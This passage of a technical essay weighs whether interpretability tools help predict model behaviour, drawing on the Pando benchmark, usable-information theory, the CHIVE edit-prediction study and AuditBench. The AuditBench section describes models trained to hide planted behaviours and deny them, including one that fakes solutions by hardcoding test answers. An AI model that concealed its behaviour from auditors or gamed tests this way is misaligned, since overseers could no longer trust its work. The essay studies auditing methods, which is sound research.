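| Tree voting | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Lead of relevance patching over tree voting | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Tree voting uses no explanation and no white-box signal, yet it closes almost half of the gap between queries alone and relevance patching in the first column, about half in the second and nearly all in the third. At least some of the apparent white-box gain was therefore available from the transcript, but GPT-5.1 didn't extract it.

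The remaining leads could be due to chance. If the errors in the two averages were independent, the 90% interval for the lead would run from −0.4 to 5.6 points on models without explanations, from 0.1 to 6.1 with true explanations and from −2.8 to 3.2 with misleading ones. The errors are probably not independent, because both methods are tested on the same models and do worse on those with hard trees. An interval calculated from the differences on each model would probably be narrower. Zhong and colleagues have released the individual predictions, so anyone could calculate it.

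The lead also varies with tree depth. On models without explanations, relevance patching is 0.7 points behind tree voting for one-field trees, but ahead by 3.8 points for two fields, 4.7 for three and 2.6 for four. A white-box signal may still help with the more complex rules, where many trees fit the same ten answers.

The tree-voting program has some advantages over the language models. It is built on the fact that every rule is a tree with one to four levels, and it gives each depth the same weight as the benchmark does. It also takes its candidate thresholds from the values in the test inputs. GPT-5.1 has to infer what kind of rule to look for, and its instructions to find a concise rule favour simple answers even when the true rule has four fields.

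Another advantage comes from voting. Suppose 70% of the surviving trees answer yes for a new car, and each tree is equally likely to be the true one. A majority vote gives yes and is right 70% of the time. A predictor that uses one surviving tree picked at random is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The language-model predictors must use a single written rule, so they can't combine the answers of several possible rules on each input.

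The comparison is still a fair test of the theorem, because the theorem's ideal black-box predictor has all the information the program has. The ideal predictor would also do better than the program, which samples a small fraction of the possible trees and often misses the true one at greater depths. The comparison is less relevant to a practical audit, because no auditor of an ordinary model knows that its behaviour follows a four-level tree over named fields. A tool that helps an evaluator who lacks this knowledge may be well worth using.

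The table of methods in Zhong and colleagues' code documentation lists "embedding gradients" as the program's interpretability tool, which would make it a white-box method. But the paper describes the program as needing only the labelled queries and the known input fields, and groups it with the baselines that use no language model. If the paper's description is right, the program's accuracy is a fair measure of what black-box evidence can achieve.

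A test closer to the theorem would add the relevance patching scores to the same program's inputs, for example by giving more votes to trees that use high-scoring fields. Any rise in accuracy would then mostly reflect new information, with less influence from GPT-5.1's weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues did not run this test, and they report no estimate of I(Y;W|D,V,X) for any tool, which would be needed to compare a gain with the bound. The measured gains mix new information with usable information, meaning what a particular kind of predictor can extract from the evidence it has.

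### Retrained models and simpler rules

The tools' performance may also depend on how the researchers trained the models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a model organism should stay close to the model it came from in everything except the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested the 80 car models from *Pando* that give no explanation. On a standard test of chat quality, these models averaged 86% of the original Gemma model's score. A judge model also distinguished their reasoning on school maths problems from the original model's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

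Wang and colleagues then trained 80 new models on the same decision rules with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The new models followed their rules as accurately as *Pando* requires but kept more of their general abilities. The judge could identify their reasoning only 53% to 58% of the time.

They next ran nine of *Pando*'s methods on both sets of models. For the logit lens, changes in the models' general knowledge, chat quality and two measures of naturalness explained 25% of the variance in its change in accuracy, beyond what tree depth explained. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Circuit tracing also showed a relationship, though one that was not robust to leaving out individual models.

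This correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat queries alone on the retrained models, but it does suggest that *Pando*'s negative results depend partly on its training method. The conditional mutual information depends on both the tool and the population of models, so it can differ between two populations that follow the same rules but represent them differently.

Wang and colleagues also found that many of the trees are simpler than they look, because *Pando* assigns the outcomes at random and both branches below a check sometimes lead to the same answer. In one model with a three-field tree, the answer depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods predicted it perfectly. In another, the answer depended on brand, number of seats and price, and the average accuracy was 63%.

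| Fields checked by the tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose answers one field reproduces exactly | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | 100% | 83% | 80% | 71% |

The best one-field rule here is the one that best fits all 100 test inputs, chosen with knowledge of the answers. A single field reproduced the answers of 32 of the 80 models, not just the 20 intended. The *Pando* paper states that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its tree has levels, but given this result, that is wrong for many of the rules.

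The share of two-field trees that reduce to one field is about what one would expect. Balanced answers require two of the four outcomes to be yes and two to be no, which can be arranged in six ways. In two of the six, the second field makes no difference. In two more, the first field makes no difference if both branches check the second in the same way. So between a third and two-thirds of these trees should reduce to one field.

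This affects the results by depth more than the overall averages. Suppose half of the models counted as two-field, across all scenarios, are really one-field, and both methods predict them as accurately as other one-field models. Then on the genuine two-field models, queries alone score only about 73% and relevance patching about 84%, a lead of about 11 points instead of the reported 6.5. The F1 scores avoid this problem because Zhong and colleagues identified the relevant fields by their effect on the model's output.

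The hidden differences in complexity also explain why, among the original models, every language-model predictor was more accurate on models that had kept more of their general abilities. This was true even of the predictor given queries alone, whose only information about the model was ten correct applications of its rule. Wang and colleagues found that simpler rules are easier to recover and also damage the model less during training. Once they controlled for the accuracy of the best one-field rule, the correlation largely disappeared.

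### Repeated runs

A predictor's accuracy can vary widely between runs on the same model. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching predictor five times on a model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and the accuracies were 0.76, 0.87, 0.47, 0.57 and 0.77. Three of the written rules relied mainly on interior and price, one combined interior with condition and drivetrain, and one used only fuel economy. On a model whose rule used only one field, all five runs produced the right rule and scored 1.00.

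The variation comes from GPT-5.1, which does not always write the same rule from the same evidence. In a quick check of four models during the automated search, identical code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another, so Claude Code switched to a larger set. Wang and colleagues ran every trial five times, dropped the highest and lowest results, and averaged the other three.

Averaging over 240 models removes most of this noise. If every model varied as much as the one with the three-field rule, the standard error from this source alone would be about one point. The actual error is smaller because the one-field models are stable. The confidence intervals include this noise, since they are calculated from the spread of results across models. Still, a difference of about a point between two tools means little, and a single run on a single model can't show that a tool works.

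### Using Pando as a sanity check

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are much simpler than the ones an auditor would care about. The models are small, the rules are artificial, and each field appears by name in the description. A real model's decision may depend on something that no particular words express, such as the user's apparent intentions. The evaluator also can't choose its queries, although a well-chosen query can be as informative as several random ones when many rules still fit. The researchers suggest studying larger models, less explicit features and adaptive queries.

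The simplicity probably favours the gradient-based methods. Each field occupies its own few words, so the sum of those words' scores is a natural measure of the field's importance. In ordinary text, it is often unclear how to group words into the factors that a decision depends on. The gain of 3.7 to 6.4 points over queries alone is therefore weak evidence that relevance patching would help in a real audit.

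Zhong and colleagues put more weight on the failures. They argue that a method that performs poorly in such a favourable setting is unlikely to succeed at the harder task of auditing a real model. *Pando* is therefore most useful as a sanity check that a tool should pass before anyone relies on it for an audit.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the setting favours every tool. That is doubtful for sparse autoencoders, which were trained on the original models but used to describe a rule that fine-tuning added later, and for the logit lens, given Wang and colleagues' results. A tool that fails on *Pando* might still describe behaviour that a model acquired in its original training, so a failure is a reason to check how the tool and the models were prepared before rejecting the tool.

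## Information that a limited predictor can use

The square-root bound compares ideal predictors, but in *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues measured the accuracies of two language models. A real predictor can gain more from a tool than the bound allows, or gain nothing even when the bound is large.

Call the gap between a predictor's accuracy and the optimal accuracy for the same evidence its shortfall. Then

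measured gain = optimal gain + shortfall without the tool − shortfall with the tool.

The bound limits only the gain of an optimal predictor. A limited predictor's measured gain can exceed the bound by as much as the predictor fell short of optimal without the tool, because the tool can help it make better use of evidence it already had. In *Pando* this shortfall was probably a few points, since the tree-voting program scored 2 to 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the same ten answers.

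### Two cryptographic examples

Suppose each model in a population holds two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long and different for every model. Every transcript includes the product of the model's two primes. The test input specifies a position in the middle of the smaller prime's binary form, and the model answers yes if the digit there is 1.

The product determines both primes, so an ideal predictor is always right. But nobody knows how to factor such a large product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so a real predictor can do little better than guess. A white-box tool then reads the smaller prime from the model's weights. The tool adds no new information, so the bound on the gain is zero, yet the real predictor's accuracy rises from about 50% to 100%.

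Conversely, a signal can carry information that a limited predictor cannot use. In the two-field example, a tool that identifies the copied field adds 0.347 nats and raises optimal accuracy from 0.75 to 1. Suppose the tool encrypts the field's name with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can easily decrypt it. An ideal predictor could still recover the name by trying every private key, because each encrypted report has only one possible decryption. The report therefore still carries the full 0.347 nats, but it does not improve the predictions of an evaluator without the private key.

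The encryption in this example must mix in random padding, because otherwise the evaluator could encrypt "A" and "B" and see which one matches the report. It also can't use a secret random key as long as the message, since the report would then carry no information even for an ideal predictor.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues give a similar example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are of little use to anyone who can't break the code.

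Limited memory can have the same effect as limited time. Suppose a model answers yes if an odd number of the fields in some hidden subset say yes. With n yes-or-no fields, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to determine the subset. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner needs exponentially many examples if its memory grows more slowly than n². A tool that identified the subset would give an ideal predictor no new information but would help such a learner a lot.

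### Defining usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with the best predictor in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers or all programs that finish within a minute. They write the family as a script V, but V already stands for the explanation, so F is clearer. Each predictor f in F takes some evidence and returns a probability for each answer. The uncertainty that remains after seeing W is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach:

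H_F(Y|W) = inf E[−ln f(Y|W)], over all f in F.

Here "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value, or the value that the best predictors approach. With H_F(Y) for the lowest loss without any evidence, the **usable information** is

I_F(W→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|W).

If F contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If F contains only linear predictions of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is the amount of variance that linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues also require that F let predictors ignore the evidence: if a predictor in F gives some forecast for one input, F must also include a predictor that gives that forecast for every input.

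To compare a tool with black-box evidence, an evaluator needs a conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide:

I_F(W→Y|Z) = H_F(Y|Z) − H_F(Y|Z,W).

In the prime-number example, predictors that run in a reasonable time can use about 0.693 nats of information from the signal, although the conditional mutual information is zero. In the encryption example, the conditional mutual information is 0.347 nats, but these predictors can use none of it.

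A simple family of predictors can fail to use information that its inputs contain. In the earlier example with a hidden switch, the model answers yes if exactly one of field A and switch B is yes. A tool that reports B adds 0.693 nats for an ideal predictor that sees A. The tool adds nothing for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, because its best forecast is 0.5 with or without B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form.

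### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

Hewitt and colleagues developed the conditional version for experiments with probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers often train one probe on the activations and another on a simpler baseline, then subtract the scores. The difference can mislead when the two inputs contain different information. Suppose the baseline is the word itself, and the activations identify a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words are not ambiguous, so the activations would score below the baseline even though they supply the information it lacks.

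Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes. One also receives the activations, and the other receives zeros in their place. The difference in their log loss estimates the conditional usable information.

In ELMo, an early language model, subtraction and conditional probing gave somewhat different results for part of speech. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the drop measured by subtraction therefore came from losing information that the baseline already had. For the sentiment of a sentence, the first layer's figure was 0.18 bits with subtraction and 0.17 with conditional probing. An extra input can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so this small decrease must come from rounding or estimation error.

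*Pando*'s comparison between a tool and an explanation has the same weakness as simple subtraction, because neither predictor gets both.

### What changes when predictors are limited

Usable information is still never negative, because the family includes predictors that ignore the tool. The chain rule also still holds, so the usable information from two tools together equals what the first adds to Z plus what the second adds to Z and the first tool combined.

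The most important difference is that processing can create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. In the encryption example, decrypting the report raises the usable information from zero to 0.347 nats. In the hidden-switch example, adding a column that shows whether A and B differ lets logistic regression predict every answer, even though the column contains nothing new for an ideal predictor. A tool that describes activations in words may help in the same way. The description can't contain more information than the activations, but a language model may predict much better from a sentence than from thousands of raw numbers.

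Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with videos of handwritten digits that move according to a fixed rule. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, because the movement is deterministic. For their predictor, an image model, the usable information tended to fall as the frames got further apart, though irregularly. They used this information to recover the order of frames that were less than nine steps apart.

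Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, a limited predictor can easily compute the product of two large primes, but knowing the product is of little practical help in predicting the primes.

Using a larger family of predictors can reduce or increase the usable information in a tool. In the prime-number example, allowing enough computation to factor the product would reduce the tool's contribution from 0.693 nats to zero, because the baseline would improve. In the encryption example, allowing enough computation to break the code would raise the tool's contribution from zero to 0.347 nats.

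How much information one family of predictors can use is also a poor guide to how much another can use. Xu and colleagues studied methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from data by training against a classifier that learns to recover it. On three datasets, the methods hid the attribute well from the type of classifier used in training, but other types could usually recover more of it. An evaluator who finds that one predictor gains nothing from a tool therefore can't conclude that another would gain nothing.

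When I(Y;W|Z) = 0, the conditional usable information can still be positive, as the prime-number example shows. Hewitt and colleagues prove that this information is zero if W is independent of the pair (Y, Z), which is a stronger condition. A tool that reports coin tosses meets this condition, but the tool that reports a prime does not, because the prime is related to the product in the transcript.

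Usable information can't simply replace mutual information in the square-root bound either. Suppose every predictor in a family must give "yes" a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's answers are evenly split, the black-box evidence doesn't help, and a tool reveals each answer. The predictor's log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, so the usable information is 0.095 nats. The bound would limit the gain in accuracy to 0.22, but accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1. The proof of the bound relies on probabilities that are correct given the evidence, whereas this predictor gives a probability of only 0.55 to an answer the tool has already revealed.

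### The dispute over probing

Researchers disagreed in 2020 and 2021 about what probes measure. Many preferred simple probes, because a complex probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the activations. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that if a probe is used to estimate mutual information, the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. They saw no difference, in terms of information, between learning the task and finding what the activations encode about it.

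This view led Pimentel and colleagues to the awkward conclusion that BERT's activations contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself. A perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about BERT. They accepted that BERT might make the information easier to extract, and they asked for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one.

Hewitt and colleagues replied that the argument shows only that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. Arbitrary numbers, a different one for each sentence, would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's activations do. Usable information distinguishes the two because BERT converts the sentences into a form that makes the property easier for a simple classifier to predict. The choice of which family of predictors to allow then becomes a hypothesis about how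 the model stores the property. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct, so researchers who choose different families can still reach different answers.

In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed another measure, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. It favours activations from which a probe can learn efficiently, whereas usable information depends only on how well the best probe in the family performs.

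Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped make the original argument, revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) by limiting the amount of data rather than the complexity of the probe. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the reduction in log loss for a learner that starts with some beliefs and has seen a given number of examples. As the number of examples grows without limit, the measure approaches true mutual information if the learner's assumptions allow for the true distribution. Otherwise, under suitable conditions, it approaches usable information.

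Unlike usable information, their measure can be negative. In one of their examples, two unrelated variables each have two equally common values, but a learner wrongly assigns a probability of two-thirds to their matching. Its log loss is 0.693 nats if it ignores the other variable and 0.752 if it uses it, so the information is −0.059 nats. Likewise, an evaluator who trusts a worthless tool predicts worse than one who ignores it.

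Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in practice too. They trained probes in four languages on varying amounts of data, up to all that was available. With few English examples of the grammatical relations between words, representations from BERT and similar models made the predictions worse, because the probes overfitted the long lists of activations. A simpler representation, with one fixed vector per word, helped even with the smallest amounts of data. For part of speech, random vectors for each word needed more data but slowly approached the results of the learned vectors, as one would expect if both identify the word equally well.

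Pimentel and colleagues' original argument is correct about ideal predictors, but the replies are also correct that researchers usually want to know something else. An evaluator who predicts a model's decisions may want to measure both mutual information and usable information. The first shows whether internal access supplies anything that the black-box evidence lacks, and the second shows whether a particular predictor benefits, even if the tool only saves it some work.

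### The cost of finding a predictor

The definition of usable information limits what a predictor can do, but not how hard it is to find. If every model in the prime-number example used the same two primes, the family of fast predictors would include one with the smaller prime written into it. The tool would then add no usable information, even though nobody could find this predictor without the tool. The tool adds usable information in the original example only because the primes differ between models and no fast predictor could store them all.

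Finzi and colleagues make this criticism in general terms and propose a single time limit for both training and prediction. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, which is the program's length plus its log loss on the data. The program's length, which they call the **epiplexity**, roughly measures how much structure a limited observer can learn. The log loss, which they call the time-bounded entropy, roughly measures what looks random to that observer.

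Computation can provably create time-bounded entropy if secure pseudorandom generators exist. These generators are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit sequence, the sequence has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy but nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy. Its epiplexity, the amount of structure a fast program can find in it, is close to zero.

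Finzi and colleagues also tested language models on cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the result, so an ideal predictor would always be right. The models quickly learned to predict the result for rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training continued.

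Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. For an ideal predictor, the total information is the same in either order. With enough computation, putting the position first gave both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. They suggest that working backwards from the position to the moves forces a model to learn more about the board.

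Epiplexity measures how much a predictor learns from the data, which may or may not help an evaluator with a particular decision, so it is not a substitute for conditional usable information. Time-bounded entropy is closer to what an evaluator needs because it measures prediction loss and also accounts for the computation used to find the predictor.

### Estimating the information from two predictors

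An evaluator can estimate conditional usable information by training or prompting two predictors, one given only Z and the other given both Z and W. Each predictor gives a probability for every decision in a held-out set. The estimate is the average log loss with only Z minus the average log loss with both. The table gives a small example.

| Probability given to the model's actual answer | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average log loss |
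|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.417 |
| With the tool | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.338 |

The estimate is 0.079 nats, but four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the differences in loss had a standard deviation of 0.4, then 1,000 independent decisions would give a 90% interval of about ±0.02 nats. Decisions by the same model are not independent, because they follow the same rule, so the evaluator should average the differences within each model before calculating the interval.

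The predictors in *Pando* answer only yes or no. Log loss can't score these answers directly, because a wrong answer given with certainty has infinite loss. One solution is to give every answer the same confidence, equal to the predictor's overall accuracy. On models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy from 0.750 to 0.797, which lowers the log loss calculated this way by about 0.06 nats. This figure is derived entirely from the accuracies, so it can't independently test the bound. An independent test would require the predictors to state their own probabilities.

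Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become reliable with enough data, provided that the family of predictors isn't too complex. Their guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. If every probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, then with 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the error could be as large as 0.23 nats plus a term for the family's complexity. The guarantee therefore couldn't confirm that a tool adds 0.06 nats. The interval from held-out data is much narrower, but it applies only to the two predictors that the evaluator found, which may not be the best in the family.

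A prompted language model can't always ignore irrelevant text, so a long and confusing tool output can make its predictions worse, as circuit tracing did for GPT-5.1. The estimate of usable information can then be negative, even though usable information is by definition at least zero.

### Why the difference is not a bound

The difference in log loss is also an unreliable estimate of I(Y;W|Z). A predictor's average loss equals the true conditional entropy plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probabilities to the predictor's. Let k₀ be this divergence without the tool and k₁ the divergence with it. Then

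difference in log loss = I(Y;W|Z) + k₀ − k₁.

Neither k₀ nor k₁ can be negative, but either can be larger than the other. The difference is therefore too high if the predictor without the tool is further from ideal than the predictor with it, and too low if the reverse is true. The two cryptographic examples are extreme cases.

| Example (all figures in nats) | I(Y;W\|Z) | k₀ | k₁ | Difference in log loss |
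|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reports a prime factor | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The tool reports an encrypted field name | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |

Pimentel and colleagues derive the same error term for probes and use it to explain their negative estimates. They recommend training each probe to minimise its own loss, which reduces both k₀ and k₁. But improving only one predictor can make the estimate worse if the two errors had cancelled out.

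Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, likewise state that usable information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. The problem is mild when there is no black-box evidence. The baseline then needs only the rate at which the model answers yes, which is easy to estimate, so k₀ is close to zero and the difference can exceed the true information only slightly. Predicting well from a transcript and an explanation is much harder, so k₀ can be large.

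Researchers who know how the models were made can sometimes remove this problem. In *Pando*, a more thorough version of the tree-voting program could calculate nearly correct probabilities from the transcript. If k₀ were close to zero, any clear improvement in log loss from adding the tool would be evidence of new information. An auditor of an ordinary model has no nearly correct baseline of this kind.

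Methods that estimate mutual information directly don't avoid the difficulty. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that no estimator works well on every finite dataset. The number of samples that traditional methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even with only two bins per dimension, 40 dimensions would give about a trillion cells to fill with samples.

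Abdelaleem and colleagues found that neural networks can estimate mutual information much better when the data have a simple hidden structure. In one test, they generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from 10 hidden dimensions. With unlimited data, the best networks recovered the true information over most of the range tested. With limited data, estimates on the training set rose past the true value with no visible warning, while estimates on held-out data rose and then collapsed. The researchers therefore stop training when the held-out estimate peaks. Even then, an evaluator would have to calculate I(Y;W|Z) by subtracting an estimate of I(Y;Z) from an estimate of I(Y;W,Z), and the errors in those estimates could easily hide a small contribution from the tool.

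### Testing for no new information

An evaluator might ask only whether the tool adds any new information. A statistical test of conditional independence uses a sample of decisions, tool outputs and black-box evidence to check whether W and Y appear to be related given Z. If they are unrelated given Z, a test at the 5% level should find a relationship at most 5% of the time.

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence can work for continuous data without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

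The reason is that a continuous number has infinitely many digits, and any of them could contain the answer. Suppose the tool adds information, and Z includes the exact probability that the model gave to one of its earlier answers. Now imagine a second population of models that is the same except that the thousandth binary digit of this probability is 1 if the model's next decision is yes and 0 if it is no. In the second population, Z determines Y, so the tool adds nothing and the test may report a dependence at most 5% of the time. A test that doesn't use the thousandth digit reports a dependence equally often in both populations, so the 5% limit also applies in the first, where the dependence is real. If the test does use this digit, the same argument works with a later one.

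The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an audit, because transcripts are text and computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. But much the same problem arises whenever the evidence rarely repeats. With about 16 trillion possible car descriptions, two models in *Pando* are very unlikely to have the same transcript and test input. Each value of Z therefore comes with only one tool output and one decision, so the evaluator can't tell from them whether the two are related. The evaluator must also assume something, such as that similar transcripts lead to similar decisions, or that a certain family of predictors comes close to the correct probabilities.

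Researchers who train their own models can rely less on such assumptions by asking every model the same ten yes-or-no questions, which allow only 1,024 possible transcripts. Among tens of thousands of models that give no explanation, many would share a transcript. The researchers could then check directly whether the tool's output separates models with the same transcript that answer yes to a new input from those that answer no. Training that many models would be expensive, and *Pando* has only 240 of this kind.

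## White-box tools tested in audits and on everyday behaviour

*Pando* measures what white-box tools add when researchers have planted a simple rule in a small model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, using their task of predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change what a model does. None of the tools improved the predictions, although tools of the same kinds had helped in audits of fine-tuned models.

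### Predicting the effect of an edit

Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts from 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and investigates it by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. The target model then answers each edited prompt 30 times.

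Each test question is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator tried only edits that it thought might matter. Filters then remove vague mechanisms, edits that change several things at once and results that don't repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

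The baseline predictor is given the conversation, the behaviour's usual frequency and a description of the edit, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Other predictors can also query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

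| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's score clearly worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. They still didn't help when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and the amount of output per query, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

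The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit required the chatbot to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction. In another case, Gemma called a software tool and passed it the name of a streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a different tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

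Overall, the tools made Opus 4.8 more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. There were slightly more true claims than false ones, so overall accuracy fell by about two points. The AUROC changed less, because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims.

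### Clues that repeat the transcript

The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but not the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the natural-language autoencoder's output for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The share was 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions for every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

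Weaker clues were common. A second judge, who didn't know which claims were true, found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, knowing whether a claim has a clue provides about 0.015 nats of information about whether it is true. Someone with no other evidence could use this to raise their accuracy from 50% to 58.5%. But when Karvonen and colleagues added the frequency of clues to the prediction from the transcript, the AUROC rose by only 0.001. The clues were therefore informative alone but almost entirely redundant with the transcript, at least as the judge recorded them.

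CHIVE measures usable information, and three strong language models could extract almost none from these tools beyond what they had already found in the transcript. This result is not evidence about the conditional mutual information, which is close to zero for any tool when all the claims concern one model with fixed weights. Karvonen and colleagues leave two explanations open. The activations may lack the causal link, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights or circuits, or they may contain it in a form that current tools miss.

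The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them could reproduce the experiment whose result the predictor has to forecast. This excludes steering, which adds a vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. It also excludes replacing activations with those from another input. If replacement were allowed, someone who suspected that a function's parameter names had caused Gemma's error could insert the activations for neutral names and see whether the error disappeared.

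Nobody knows how well a predictor with read-only access could do, and some effects may be impossible to foresee without trying the edit. If the best possible read-only predictor had an AUROC of 0.82, the tools could add almost nothing, but if it had 0.95, they missed a lot. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report only the difference from the transcript-only predictor, which doesn't require knowing the best possible AUROC.

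### Audits of fine-tuned models

White-box tools have done better in some audits of models with planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, freely question a model with a hidden behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

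The effect of adding a white-box tool depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. They taught the behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess to it, either by having them imitate good denials or by using KTO, which also penalises confessions.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained to imitate denials | Trained with KTO |
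|---|---|---|
| Documents | Average success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% with white-box tools | Falls by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | About 34% with or without white-box tools | Falls by 3.8 points |

The best black-box tools helped much more. One has an auxiliary model write varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside the chat format. It raised success to 58.0% across all the models. Similar tools that prefill the target's reply or have it write the user's next message reached 51.6% and 53.2%, respectively.

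How useful a white-box tool appears depends on the baseline. Some models have a hidden behaviour of criticising proposals to regulate AI when a user asks about specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and imitation, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so the information was also available by querying the model in other ways.

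The theorem requires the transcript to be held fixed, but these comparisons don't do that. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count the tools' output, so an agent whose tool runs many prompts at once sees many more of the target's answers than an agent that has to write each question itself. The white-box tools also add new material, because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle run on 50 generic prompts chosen in advance, and the steering tools return extra answers from the target. Part of any change in success could come from this additional evidence. A test closer to the theorem would give the chat-only agent the target's answers to the same 50 prompts.

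The agent also got only one additional tool at a time, so *AuditBench* doesn't show whether an activation oracle would help an agent that already had the best black-box tool, which is the comparison that matters for the elicitation confounder.

Some of the tools' failures come from how the agent used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, the agent never called it. In another case, the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output lacks information.

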